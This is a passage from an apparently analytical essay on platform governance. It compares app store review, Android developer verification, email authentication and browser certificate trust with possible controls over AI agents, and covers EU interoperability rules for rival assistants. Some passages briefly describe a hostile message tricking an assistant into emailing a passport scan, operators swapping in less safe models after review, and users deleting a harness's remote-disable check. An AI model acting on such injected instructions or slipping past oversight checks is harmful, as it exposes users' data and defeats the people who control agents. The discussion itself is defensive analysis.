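| Stopped before listing | Over 2 million submissions, including nearly 800,000 updates | Over 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,000 | Over 80,000 |
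| Fraud blocked | Over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions | 266 million risky attempts to install apps from outside the store |

Apple rejected about 22% of the 9.1 million app submissions it reviewed, though not every rejected app was dangerous. It turned down over 371,000 for copying other apps, being spam or misleading users, and over 443,000 for privacy violations.

These counts show that reviewers stop a great deal, but they can't show how much gets through:

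apps blocked = harmful apps submitted × share that reviewers catch

A store that blocks 90,000 harmful apps might have caught 90% of 100,000 and missed 10,000, or caught 30% of 300,000 and missed 210,000.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Google blocked 2.36 million apps and banned 158,000 developer accounts in 2024, and both figures fell in 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* interprets the decline as a sign that fewer malicious apps are reaching review, but less effective review would also lower the numbers. Apple's rejections rose from 1.9 million, which heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers* takes as a sign of growing danger, but better detection could also explain the increase. IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* points out that the two companies use different methods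 and neither publishes audited figures.

In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that it had approved as ordinary games or utilities, such as calculators, but that later changed to commit financial fraud.

### What outsiders found

Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, measured what app store review misses. They used records from June to September 2019 from 12 million Android devices with a security company's software installed. They counted an app as unwanted if enough antivirus programs flagged it, so the category includes aggressive advertising software as well as malware.

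| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of the source's apps that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87% | 67% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Web downloads | Under 0.1% | Not given | 3.8% |

Google Play was the safest large source, but most unwanted apps still came from it because most apps did. In the last column, other stores appear about five times as risky as Google Play. The shares of installs imply a smaller difference of about 2.4 times, calculated as (10.4 ÷ 5.7) ÷ (67 ÷ 87). The two results may differ because the last column counts apps, while the others count installs.

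Amazon's and Vivo's stores were almost as safe as Google Play, while users of some other large stores were up to 19 times as likely to encounter an unwanted app. A store can therefore be fairly safe without being the only one. The data is seven years old and includes few devices in China, where stores other than Google Play are most important.

Google's *Android developer verification* gives a much larger estimate of the difference, with over 90 times more malware from sources outside Google Play than on it. That figure covers only malware and comes from a company with a commercial interest in its store, so it isn't directly comparable with the one from Kotzias and colleagues.

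Other investigations looked for particular kinds of harmful app. In January 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could digitally undress women in photographs, although both companies ban such apps. Apple then removed 24, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Google suspended several but wouldn't say how many. In April, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), the group found that both stores were still approving some of these apps and sometimes led users to them through search suggestions and advertisements. The investigators searched for one type of app, so their results don't show how often app review fails overall.

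The security company Kaspersky found 26 apps in Apple's store that imitated well-known cryptocurrency wallets. They contained simple games, calculators or to-do lists, and opened web pages designed to get users to install infected wallet software. SecurityWeek reports that Kaspersky thought some of the malicious features would probably work only after a later update. The publishers had passed Apple's identity check, perhaps under false or borrowed names.

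Developers can change an app without submitting an update for review. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks that deliver new code directly to installed apps. The major stores restrict this, but developers still use the frameworks, and the paper concludes that checks before release are no longer enough.

### Identity checks for apps from outside the store

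Sideloading means installing an app from outside an official store. Google is trying to keep developers accountable for sideloaded apps without banning sideloading. It requires developers to verify their identity and register their apps, wherever they distribute them. Registration identifies the developer but doesn't include a review of the app.

Google opened Android verification to all developers in March 2026. Its verification rules took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand for apps from participating stores (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The global rollout begins in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Over the following months, Google will extend the rules to every source of apps on certified Android devices.

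*Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) describes how people can still install unregistered apps. The user has to change a hidden setting, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The delay is meant to protect people from fraudsters who talk victims through an installation over the phone. Like the switching cost in the leverage condition for refusals, it discourages someone with a weak reason to continue but not a determined user. Google says experienced users can also install apps from a computer.

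Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without showing identification or paying a fee, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of installs. That suggests most users will see little disruption, but it doesn't show that the remaining apps are the harmful ones.

The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers will have to give Google their government identification, sign its contract and pay. It also says there will be no way to opt out, but users can opt out through the slow process. The campaign's objection is stronger for developers with good reason to remain anonymous, such as someone who writes a messaging app for dissidents. The rules have applied for only two months in four countries, which is too short to show whether they reduce fraud.

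### Commercial and political uses of the same power

In August 2020, Apple removed the game Fortnite from its App Store after the game's maker, Epic Games, added a payment method that avoided Apple's commission. Apple also threatened to close Epic's other developer accounts, which would have disrupted Unreal Engine, software that many companies use to build games. A federal judge barred Apple from closing those accounts but let it keep Fortnite out of the store. In 2021 the judge ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay, and in 2025 she found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed that order.

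According to 9to5Mac, Apple argued in its disputes with developers that its commission of up to 30% partly pays for keeping the store safe. Reviewing apps does cost money, but that doesn't explain why a commercial dispute over one game should put other companies' software at risk.

Governments have also used the stores. In October 2019, Apple removed HKmap.live, which Hong Kong protesters used to track the police, after criticism in Chinese state media. In September 2021, on the first day of Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app that recommended candidates, made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, which let people report sightings of US immigration agents, after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. Bondi said the app endangered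 the agents, while its developer called it protected speech.

These are not isolated requests. By its own count, Apple removed 1,474 apps in 2022 after government demands, 1,435 of them in China.

Developer verification could extend this power beyond the stores. Android users have been able to get a removed app from its developer's website. If a government persuaded Google to cancel the developer's registration, users would have to go through the 24-hour process before installing the app.

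### Which controls would work for agents

An app is mostly fixed code with a declared list of permissions. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the material it reads and a model that may change after review.

| Control | Would it work for an agent? |
|---|---|
| Developer identity | Yes, for whoever publishes the harness, tool or skill, though it doesn't identify the model |
| Review before listing | Only for the model and instructions that the reviewers tested |
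| Code signing | Yes, for files, but not for a model on someone else's servers |
| Permissions | Yes, but they need to be more precise than a phone's |
| Removal from the store | Yes, for people who have no other source |
| Remote disabling | Yes, if the agent can't run without the platform owner's software or servers |

App review loses the most effectiveness when agents can switch models. An operator could replace a booking agent's model the day after reviewers approved the agent, without changing any signed code. Experiments by Feng and colleagues showed that the new model could be just as good at ordinary work but much less safe. If an agent could use five models and each provider updated its model every two months, reviewers would have 30 model changes a year to test. Apple treats apps that transform themselves after approval as fraudulent, but changing models is routine maintenance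 for an agent.

A signature can show that nobody has altered a harness, a skill or the file of an open-weight model. But when a model runs on a provider's servers, the customer receives only its answers and can't check which version produced them. An iPhone can refuse to load unsigned code, but signing can't control everything that directs an agent, because an ordinary sentence on a web page can change what the agent does. An agent that accepted only signed text couldn't browse the web or read most email.

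Permissions carry over better because the operating system can enforce them whichever model makes the request. *AgentBound* (2025) adapts Android's permissions to MCP tool servers, so an agent that searches the web, for instance, would need the internet permission. But that permission alone would let the travel company's agent send a passport number to a stranger as well as search for a hotel. The rules would also have to cover which sites the agent may contact and what it may send.

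Asking the user for permission each time is less practical for an agent than for a phone app. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) points out that a phone app typically needs only a few kinds of data while it runs, whereas an agent may need many for one request and can't always list them in advance. Users who see too many permission prompts may approve them all. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that malicious skills can exploit this habit, and finds that precise permissions are still uncommon in agents.

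Whether remote disabling stops an agent depends on whether the owner disables the model or the harness. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its users could still switch to another model. Disabling the harness would stop the agent whichever model it used. For this to work, the harness would have to check with its maker before running, as employee-only iPhone apps check with Apple when first opened. Anyone running an open-source harness could delete that check.

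Apple could still block an agent's iPhone app. But if the harness, model and tools run on servers elsewhere, the app is only an interface to the agent, and the operator could offer the same agent through a website.

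## Email, the web and enforcement without an owner

No company controls email or the web the way Apple controls the iPhone. Anyone can run a mail server or publish a website without permission, just as anyone can run an open-source harness. A few large companies still police both systems. Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day when Google announced stricter rules for senders (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*).

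### Why the original protocol could not stop spam

Mail servers exchange messages using SMTP, a protocol from 1982, when the network connected relatively few institutions. The sending server states who a message is from, and the original protocol gave the receiving server no way to check, so a fraudster could put a bank's address in the From line. Sending a message also cost almost nothing, so spam could be profitable even if hardly anyone replied.

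An early defence against spam was the blocklist, a published list of network addresses that have sent it. If a server at 192.0.2.44 tries to deliver a message, the receiving server reverses the numbers and looks up 44.2.0.192 followed by the blocklist's domain name. If it gets an answer, the address is on the list, and the receiver can refuse the message without reading it. The people who keep the list can't block anything themselves, so its effect depends on how many mail providers use it.

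Network addresses are a poor form of identity. Spammers can move to new ones, and innocent customers who share a server with a spammer can end up on the list too. Engineers therefore developed three ways to connect a message to a domain name, which usually stays with its owner for longer:

- Sender Policy Framework (SPF): the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM): the sending server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key that the domain's owner has published. Signed agent requests work in much the same way.
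- Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC): the receiver compares the results of the other two checks with the address in the From line. The domain's owner also publishes a policy on what to do with messages that fail.

DMARC joined the IETF's standards track on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

### One forged message

Suppose a fraudster sends the traveller an email that appears to come from the hotel in Copenhagen and asks for the €320 again. The From line shows an address at `hotel.example`, the hotel's real domain. The fraudster also owns `deals.example` and has set up SPF and DKIM for it correctly. The traveller's mail provider could handle the message as follows:

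1. It looks up the sending server on a blocklist. The fraudster rented the server that morning, so it isn't listed.
2. It checks SPF. This check uses the return address for undeliverable mail, which readers don't normally see. The fraudster put `deals.example` there, and that domain's list includes the server, so the message passes.
3. It checks the DKIM signature. The fraudster signed the message as `deals.example`, so it passes again.
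4. It applies DMARC. The From line contains `hotel.example`, but both passes were for `deals.example`. The domains don't match, so the message fails.
5. It looks up the hotel's DMARC policy. The hotel can ask receivers to reject such messages, quarantine them (usually in the spam folder) or take no special action.
6. It decides what to do, using the policy together with its own spam filters.

The fraudster could instead use `hotel.example` as the return address, but SPF would then fail because the server isn't on the hotel's list. The fraudster would also need the hotel's private key to produce a valid DKIM signature for the hotel.

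The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), leaves the final decision on each message to the receiver. The receiver may reject a message that passes the DMARC check or accept one that fails, and it must not reject a message solely because of the domain owner's policy.

DMARC can't help if the fraudster registers a similar domain, such as `hotel-copenhagen.example`, and sends the message from it. All three checks pass because the fraudster owns that domain. Herr and Levine exclude lookalike domains and message content from DMARC's scope, and they warn that a pass doesn't mean a message is safe.

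### The bulk-sender rules

For years, many companies that sent bulk email didn't set up these checks properly. In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that they would require bulk senders to do so. Google's rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts in one day. These senders must use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy, and let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click.

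They must also keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%, or 15 complaints per 5,000 messages. A sender above the limit can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. A company that reaches the 5,000-message threshold even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

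The large providers tightened enforcement in stages. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* added similar authentication requirements for Outlook.com in 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Gmail requires all mail to have some form of authentication |
| February 2024 | Gmail's bulk-sender rules take effect |
| April 2024 | Gmail begins gradually rejecting mail that breaks them |
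| June 2024 | Deadline for one-click unsubscribing |
| May 2025 | Outlook.com sends bulk mail that fails its authentication rules to the junk folder, with rejection to follow |
| November 2025 | Gmail increases temporary and permanent rejections |

The rules had a large effect on authentication. Kumaran reported that the 2022 requirement had already cut the unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users by 75%. After the 2024 rules, they fell by another 65%, or 265 billion messages, according to Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If the 65% and the 265 billion cover the same period, about 143 billion unauthenticated messages still arrived. The figures don't show how much spam fell, since spammers can authenticate their mail too.

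Many senders did only what the rules required. Google and Microsoft accept a DMARC policy in which the sender asks receivers to take no special action against forgeries. Valimail, which sells email authentication, thinks many companies chose this setting just to get their own mail delivered. In August 2026, *The State of DMARC 2026* (Chenard, 2026) found a DMARC policy on 58.1% of the 100,000 most popular domains. The owners of only about 37% of the domains, or 64.0% of those with a policy, asked receivers to quarantine or reject forgeries. In a sample of 5.5 million domains, DMARCguard's *DMARC enforcement gap* found a policy on 30.4% and a request to quarantine or reject on 12.8%.

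Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* explains that the company started with the weakest setting to avoid disrupting legitimate mail. The US government went further in 2017, ordering federal civilian agencies to adopt DMARC and move to the reject policy within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that adoption rose from about 14% to more than 91% in 18 months. A government can give its own agencies such an order, but it has no such authority over every mail server in the world.

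### How browsers decide which certificates to trust

The web had a similar identity problem. Someone running a café's Wi-Fi network could send a traveller to a fake copy of an airline's site. To prevent this, the real site presents a certificate, a signed statement that connects its domain to a public key. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain.

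Browsers come with a list of trusted certificate authorities, known as a root store. The browser follows the chain of signatures on a site's certificate and shows a warning if it doesn't lead to an authority on the list. Authorities and browser makers agree on minimum rules in the CA/Browser Forum. The makers of browsers and other software, not the forum, decide which authorities to trust, as DigiCert, a certificate authority, notes. Browser makers receive regular audit reports on the authorities.

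In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from the long-established certificate authority Entrust. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google's complaints included late and incomplete incident reports, according to The Stack's *Google to block sites using Entrust certificates in bombshell move*. Entrust said in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) that it had misinterpreted a requirement and that its attempt to fix the problem led to more faulty certificates, though it described these as unrelated to security.

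Chrome rejected Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024. Visitors to a site that used one would see a full-page warning. Apple's cut-off was 15 November and Mozilla's was 30 November, according to DigiCert, which competes with Entrust. In early 2025, Entrust agreed to sell its public certificate business to another competitor, Sectigo.

Older certificates continued to work until they expired, so websites had time to find another authority. This penalty was practical because websites could switch easily. If they had depended on Entrust alone, Google could not have removed it without cutting users off from those sites. By contrast, when AI models are easy to replace, a user can escape the provider that is trying to enforce a rule.

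### Warnings about dangerous sites

A fraudster can get a valid certificate for a domain they own, so browsers also check addresses against lists of dangerous sites. Chrome, Firefox and Safari use Google's Safe Browsing service. If an address is on the list, the browser shows a full-page warning, which the user can usually dismiss.

In March 2024, Google said Safe Browsing protected more than 5 billion devices and showed over 3 million warnings a day. It also said the average malicious site existed for less than ten minutes, but Chrome had been updating its local list only every 30 to 60 minutes. Google therefore switched Chrome's standard protection to real-time checks, which it expected to block 25% more phishing attempts.

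Evasion can make these lists much less accurate. For *PhishFarm* (2019), Oest and colleagues created 2,380 test phishing sites and reported them to the organisations that maintain the lists. Some sites used simple tricks to hide their contents from automated checkers, such as showing the fraudulent page only to phones, and this reduced their chance of being listed by more than 55% on average. The experiment predates real-time checks, so today's rates may differ.

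Users don't always obey the warnings either. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and up to a quarter of Chrome's.

A mistake by the list's owner can affect many sites. In January 2009, someone at Google accidentally added "/" to its list of dangerous addresses. Every web address contains a slash, so Google's search results warned people about every site for roughly 40 minutes.

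### Why large receivers could set the rules

Email and the web came under control in similar ways. Engineers added a way to prove which domain a message or page came from. Companies could then judge a domain by its past behaviour, because a fraudster could no longer easily impersonate another domain. Finally, a few companies with very large numbers of users refused to deal with senders or websites that didn't comply.

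The size of these companies matters because compliance costs money. A business has a financial reason to comply with a receiver's rule if

*s* × *L* > *C*

where *s* is the share of its customers it can reach only through receivers that enforce the rule, *L* is what it would lose if it could reach no customers at all, and *C* is the cost of complying. Suppose the travel company earns €10,000 a month from customers it contacts by email, and compliance costs €500 a month. If providers that enforce the rule serve 40% of those customers, ignoring it would cost €4,000, so the company complies. If they serve 2%, it would lose only €200 and has no financial reason to comply.

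Spammers can meet the technical requirements too. But authentication links their messages to a domain, so complaints about one message affect how a provider treats later messages from that domain. A spammer can register a new domain, but it starts without a good reputation. Google tells senders to increase volume gradually, which makes it harder to send large amounts of spam from a new domain before complaints arrive.

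### The price of this arrangement

A few companies gained great power over email even though its protocol is open. *Centralization is about Control, not Protocols* (2021) argues that most people prefer a finished service to running their own system, and that large operators can provide one more cheaply. tech360.tv reported over 2.5 billion active Gmail users in 2024.

The protocol doesn't determine how concentrated a market becomes. Websites in Thailand and Iran use the same protocols, but *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024), which measured web hosting in 150 countries, found that one company served 60% of the top websites in Thailand, while none served more than 14% of those in Iran.

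The email checks also block legitimate messages. A mailing list forwards each subscriber's message to the others from its own server, which isn't on the SPF list of the sender's domain. Many lists also add a footer, which can invalidate the DKIM signature. If the sender's domain has a policy of rejecting mail that fails the checks, other providers may refuse the message. The list's software can then treat these refusals as evidence of dead addresses and unsubscribe people whose providers refused the message.

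Herr and Levine advise receivers to consider other evidence before rejecting such mail, but acknowledge that few do and that their advice is unlikely to change this. Mailing lists have adapted by rewriting the From line, often with the list's own address, which can make it harder for readers to see who wrote a message or to reply to that person. Developers have spent a decade looking for a better solution, but none is in wide use.

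Messages can also get lost through ordinary forwarding. In a comment on Microsoft's announcement, one person said a ticket seller's verification email never reached their Outlook.com account through an address they had forwarded for over 20 years. They blamed the new rules but couldn't confirm the cause. Some providers accept a message and then discard it without telling the sender.

A large company can hire specialists to deal with Gmail or Outlook.com, but a person who runs a small mail server may not know why messages disappear. Microsoft has acknowledged a problem that could cause Outlook.com to temporarily reject more mail from certain network addresses. In 2022 the programmer Carlos Fenollosa gave up running his own mail server after 23 years because, by his account, large providers kept blocking or discarding his messages even though he followed the technical standards. There seem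 to be no reliable figures on how many others have given up.

### Who could play this role for agents

For agents to come under similar control, some large receiver would have to refuse the ones that break its rules. Several kinds of company could do this:

| Possible receiver | What it could refuse | Why it might do so |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or card network | Payments by unidentified agents | Fraud costs it money and customers |
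| Large online shop | Orders by agents that break its terms | Fraud, but also protection of its own sales |
| Company that filters traffic for many websites | Visits by agents with a bad record | Websites pay it to block abuse |
| Popular AI application | Tool servers that lack security checks | Bad tools harm its users |

A company that filters web traffic is probably the closest equivalent to Gmail, because one decision it makes can protect thousands of sites. But its task is harder, because most honest visitors to a website still send unsigned requests. A mail provider can treat a missing signature as a bad sign, since legitimate bulk senders now authenticate their email.

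A website could adopt a threshold like Gmail's and require signatures only from visitors who make thousands of requests a day. This would catch some agents that copy whole websites or flood a shop with orders. It would miss an agent that makes one fraudulent purchase, and an operator could stay under the threshold by spreading requests across many network addresses.

A mail provider such as Gmail serves the person who receives spam, who may leave if the filter is bad. An AI application such as ChatGPT or Claude serves the person who instructs the agent. Its maker has a strong commercial reason to protect that user from malicious tools, but a weaker one to protect other people from what the user tells the agent to do.

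Agents may also be harder for outsiders to monitor than websites. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) describes a trade-off between security and observability. A login keeps strangers from misusing a tool server but also keeps researchers from examining what the server offers. Someone looking for dangerous tools could therefore inspect poorly protected servers more easily than well-protected ones.

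### Harm that never reaches a receiver

If an agent sends a fraudulent email, the victim's mail provider has a chance to block it. The surveillance system in Mali sends nothing to the people it was designed to monitor, so none of the companies they use can block it for them. They may not know it exists.

Reputation also works better against frequent, minor harms than against rare, severe ones. A mail provider can let a new domain send some messages, count the complaints and restrict it later. Gmail can tolerate complaint rates below 0.3% because one unwanted advertisement does little damage. An agent with a valid signature could take 5,000 harmless actions and then break into a hospital's network. The signature might help investigators find its operator, but the agent's good record would have made the hospital less likely to stop it in time.

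## Closed agent platforms or mandated interoperability

A company can enforce safety rules only on activity that passes through its own systems. It can keep more activity there by closing its platform, for instance by letting only its own AI assistant operate the other apps on a phone. This also keeps out competitors, so a regulator can't simply accept a company's claim that it closed its platform for safety. The EU has begun requiring large platforms to open to rival assistants, over objections from Apple, Google and Meta.

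### Three kinds of openness

Arguments about open agents often merge three different changes: replacing the model, replacing the harness, and opening tools and data.

If the travel company switches its agent's model from Claude to Gemini, Google's refusals, classifiers and account rules replace Anthropic's. The travel company's own spending limits, approval screens and logs stay in place.

Someone who moves from Claude Code to OpenClaw can keep the model and replace only the harness. Anthropic still receives each request and can refuse it or close the account. But OpenClaw's developers and the user, rather than Anthropic, now set the approval steps and the limits on what the agent can reach.

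A platform's owner opens its tools and data when it lets other companies' agents use them. For example, if a phone maker lets a rival assistant read messages and operate apps, that assistant comes with its own harness and model.

| Change | Who loses control | Who gains it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | The old model provider | The new model provider |
| Replacing the harness | The maker of the old harness | The maker of the new harness and whoever runs it |
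| Opening tools and data | The platform's owner | The user and the rival assistant's maker, under any conditions the law sets |

A law can require one of these changes without the others. The EU's main decision on AI assistants opens the tools and data on Android phones, but it doesn't require Google to let people replace the model inside its own assistant. Shared interfaces and ordinary contracts, rather than a regulator's order, let the travel company switch models.

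### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a 2022 EU law that regulates very large platform companies, which it calls gatekeepers. The European Commission designates each gatekeeper for particular services, and the law applies only to those services. According to the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, the designated operating systems are Google's Android, Apple's iOS and iPadOS, and Microsoft's Windows.

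Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the same features of its operating system that its own products use. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that gatekeepers can still decide which products to launch in the EU. Fines for breaking the DMA can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. As a last resort, the Commission can require a company to sell part of its business.

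As an exception, the article lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of its operating system or virtual assistant, if it justifies them. How much this allows depends on what "integrity" means. SCL's *European Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports that the Commission adopted two decisions in March 2025 on how Apple must open its devices. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) explains that the Commission interpreted the exception narrowly in these decisions. The Commission found that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications and rejected them in favour of integrity alone. It also held that Apple couldn't restrict other companies merely because it didn't trust them.

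The distinction is awkward for AI assistants. If a hostile message tricks an assistant into emailing a scan of the traveller's passport to a stranger, the traveller is seriously harmed, but the operating system still works as designed. On the narrow interpretation, a gatekeeper might struggle to justify a restriction that would have prevented the email.

### The Android decision

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must open Android to competing assistants. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, and Google had reserved many of the features an assistant needs almost entirely for Gemini.

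A traveller who prefers another company's assistant could say its wake word and ask it to book their usual hotel in Copenhagen. The assistant would find the dates in an email stored on the phone, open the hotel's app in a separate virtual window, fill in the form and keep working after the screen turns off. Each step uses a feature that the decision opens to other companies. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 such features, and Google may require certification for five.

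| Purpose | Features | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Home button, wake word | No |
| Understanding the situation | Data that apps store on the phone, suggestions based on context | Yes |
| Sensing | Live microphone, camera, screen and speaker data | No |
| Acting | Commands to apps, screen automation, system settings | Yes |
| Computing | Google's on-device models, the rival's own on-device models, running in the background | No |

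Access must be free and work as well as Gemini's, including on phones from other manufacturers. Google can't limit it to the assistant the user has chosen as the default. Most of the features must be ready by 1 August 2027, but Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

For the five sensitive features, Google must publish its final certification rules and begin accepting applications by 1 May 2027. Independent certifiers will take part, and each assessment must finish within four weeks. The rules can cover privacy, security and integrity, but can't add commercial conditions.

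The Commission's draft of April 2026 had no such system. *Keeping the Gate* criticises the addition because Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant based on a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that can cause severe and immediate harm. Wolters Kluwer objects that the decision doesn't explain how strong this evidence must be. Some conditions are also hard to test, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". A rival could therefore lose access to the most valuable features because of Google's judgement.

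Google argues that the decision goes too far because giving outside apps deep system permissions would bypass Google's safeguards and endanger users (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). On 28 September, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. The decision is binding, but proceedings of this kind don't themselves lead to fines, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

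### Siri AI on the iPhone

In response to the same law, Apple announced on 8 June that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with that year's software (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). EU users would still get it on Macs, whose operating system isn't on the DMA's list.

Apple had proposed an intermediary, called Trusted System Agent, that would receive requests from rival assistants and carry out the sensitive parts. It wanted to launch Siri AI at once and introduce the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission rejected this, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called it a request for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Associated Press). Under either description, rivals would have gained access gradually, while Siri AI would have had a head start of up to 18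 months on some features.

Euronews (2026) reports that Regnier also said Apple had failed to develop a solution that met the EU's own privacy and security standards. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the dispute by video on 30 June, but Siri AI remained blocked (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In October it was still unavailable on EU iPhones. Aymeric (2026), in *Siri AI*, cited Bloomberg as reporting that it would arrive in spring 2027 at the earliest and that Apple had used its absence to put pressure on Brussels.

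The dispute exposes a weakness in a rule based on equal treatment. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) argues that Google's easiest way to comply would be to withdraw Gemini's special features from the EU, because the Commission can require equal access but not a particular level of it. Apple's decision makes this a practical concern. Withdrawal keeps a gatekeeper from gaining an unfair lead, but it also means users can't get the features from anyone.

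### WhatsApp, and measures outside the EU

The Commission used ordinary competition law, not the DMA, to open WhatsApp to other companies' AI assistants. Meta had introduced business terms under which only its own assistant remained on the service. It later offered competitors access for a fee, which the Commission considered too high for them to sustain.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp while it investigates. Meta had five working days to comply, and the order was the first of its kind since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, and breaking it could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual revenue. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports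 that Meta planned to appeal, arguing that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid product for free. In the full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressure justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Opening WhatsApp to third-party assistants carries less risk than opening Android to them. An assistant on WhatsApp answers the messages people send it, while one that can use Android's screen automation can operate a banking app.

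The United States and the UK have taken narrower steps. In September 2025 a US federal judge barred Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute Gemini. This stops Google from paying phone makers to keep out rival assistants, but doesn't require it to give those assistants equal access to Android. The UK's competition authority designated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms in October 2025, which allows it to set rules for them. In February 2026 Apple offered the authority commitments, including a process for developers to request access to iOS features.

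### Why Anthropic limited outside harnesses

Model providers can close a platform too. In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking third-party harnesses that identified themselves as Claude Code to use customers' Claude subscriptions. In April it stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw and other third-party harnesses, so customers had to pay separately to use Claude in them.

Anthropic's reasons concerned cost, abuse and support. A subscription has a flat price, while an agent that runs all day can use far more computing power than a person typing questions. If a customer pays €100 a month and their agent uses €400 of computing, the provider loses €300. Outside harnesses also produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, which made abuse and faults harder to investigate. Customers blamed Anthropic for problems another company's harness had caused.

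Critics thought Anthropic was trying to favour Claude Code. Peter Steinberger, who founded OpenClaw and had by then joined OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own harness and then locking out open-source harnesses.

Customers could keep their harness if they paid for their own usage, which supports Anthropic's explanation about cost. It also makes abuse a less convincing reason, since someone who pays by usage can misuse Claude through a harness too. Whatever the motive, the critics are right about the effect, because a flat price that applies only in Claude Code makes every other harness relatively more expensive and so increases lock-in.

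Anthropic's limits depended on how customers paid, not on how safely a harness performed. The company could have made a stronger safety argument for limits based on safety tests. Since the harness can greatly affect how safely a model behaves, a provider might reasonably refuse to supply a model to a harness that did badly in such tests.

### Apple's security objections

Apple (2026) set out its objections to opening phones in a response to the Commission's draft Android measures. It sent the response in May, two months before the final decision. The measures don't bind Apple, but it has an interest in them because the Commission could later ask for something similar on iPhones.

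Its most persuasive objection is that the draft relied on users to decide which assistants to trust, but people may not understand what several permissions allow in combination. Apple cites a survey of 205 people who granted permissions to AI agents. None chose appropriate settings for every type of data, and 90% granted too much access. When an agent falsely claimed to need certain data, 78.2% of users shared it.

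The Commission's later certification system partly addresses this objection, because a person's consent will no longer be the only check on an assistant that operates other apps. However, the five features that can require certification don't include live data from the microphone, camera and screen, so Google can't require a certificate for that access. Users must still consent to it, and data protection law still applies.

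Apple also warns that hidden instructions could do more damage through an assistant with wide access to the phone. That danger also exists with Gemini and Siri AI. Closing a phone to rivals reduces the number of assistants an attacker can target, but it doesn't make the remaining one resistant to hidden instructions. A test that every assistant had to pass, including the platform owner's, would address the problem more directly.

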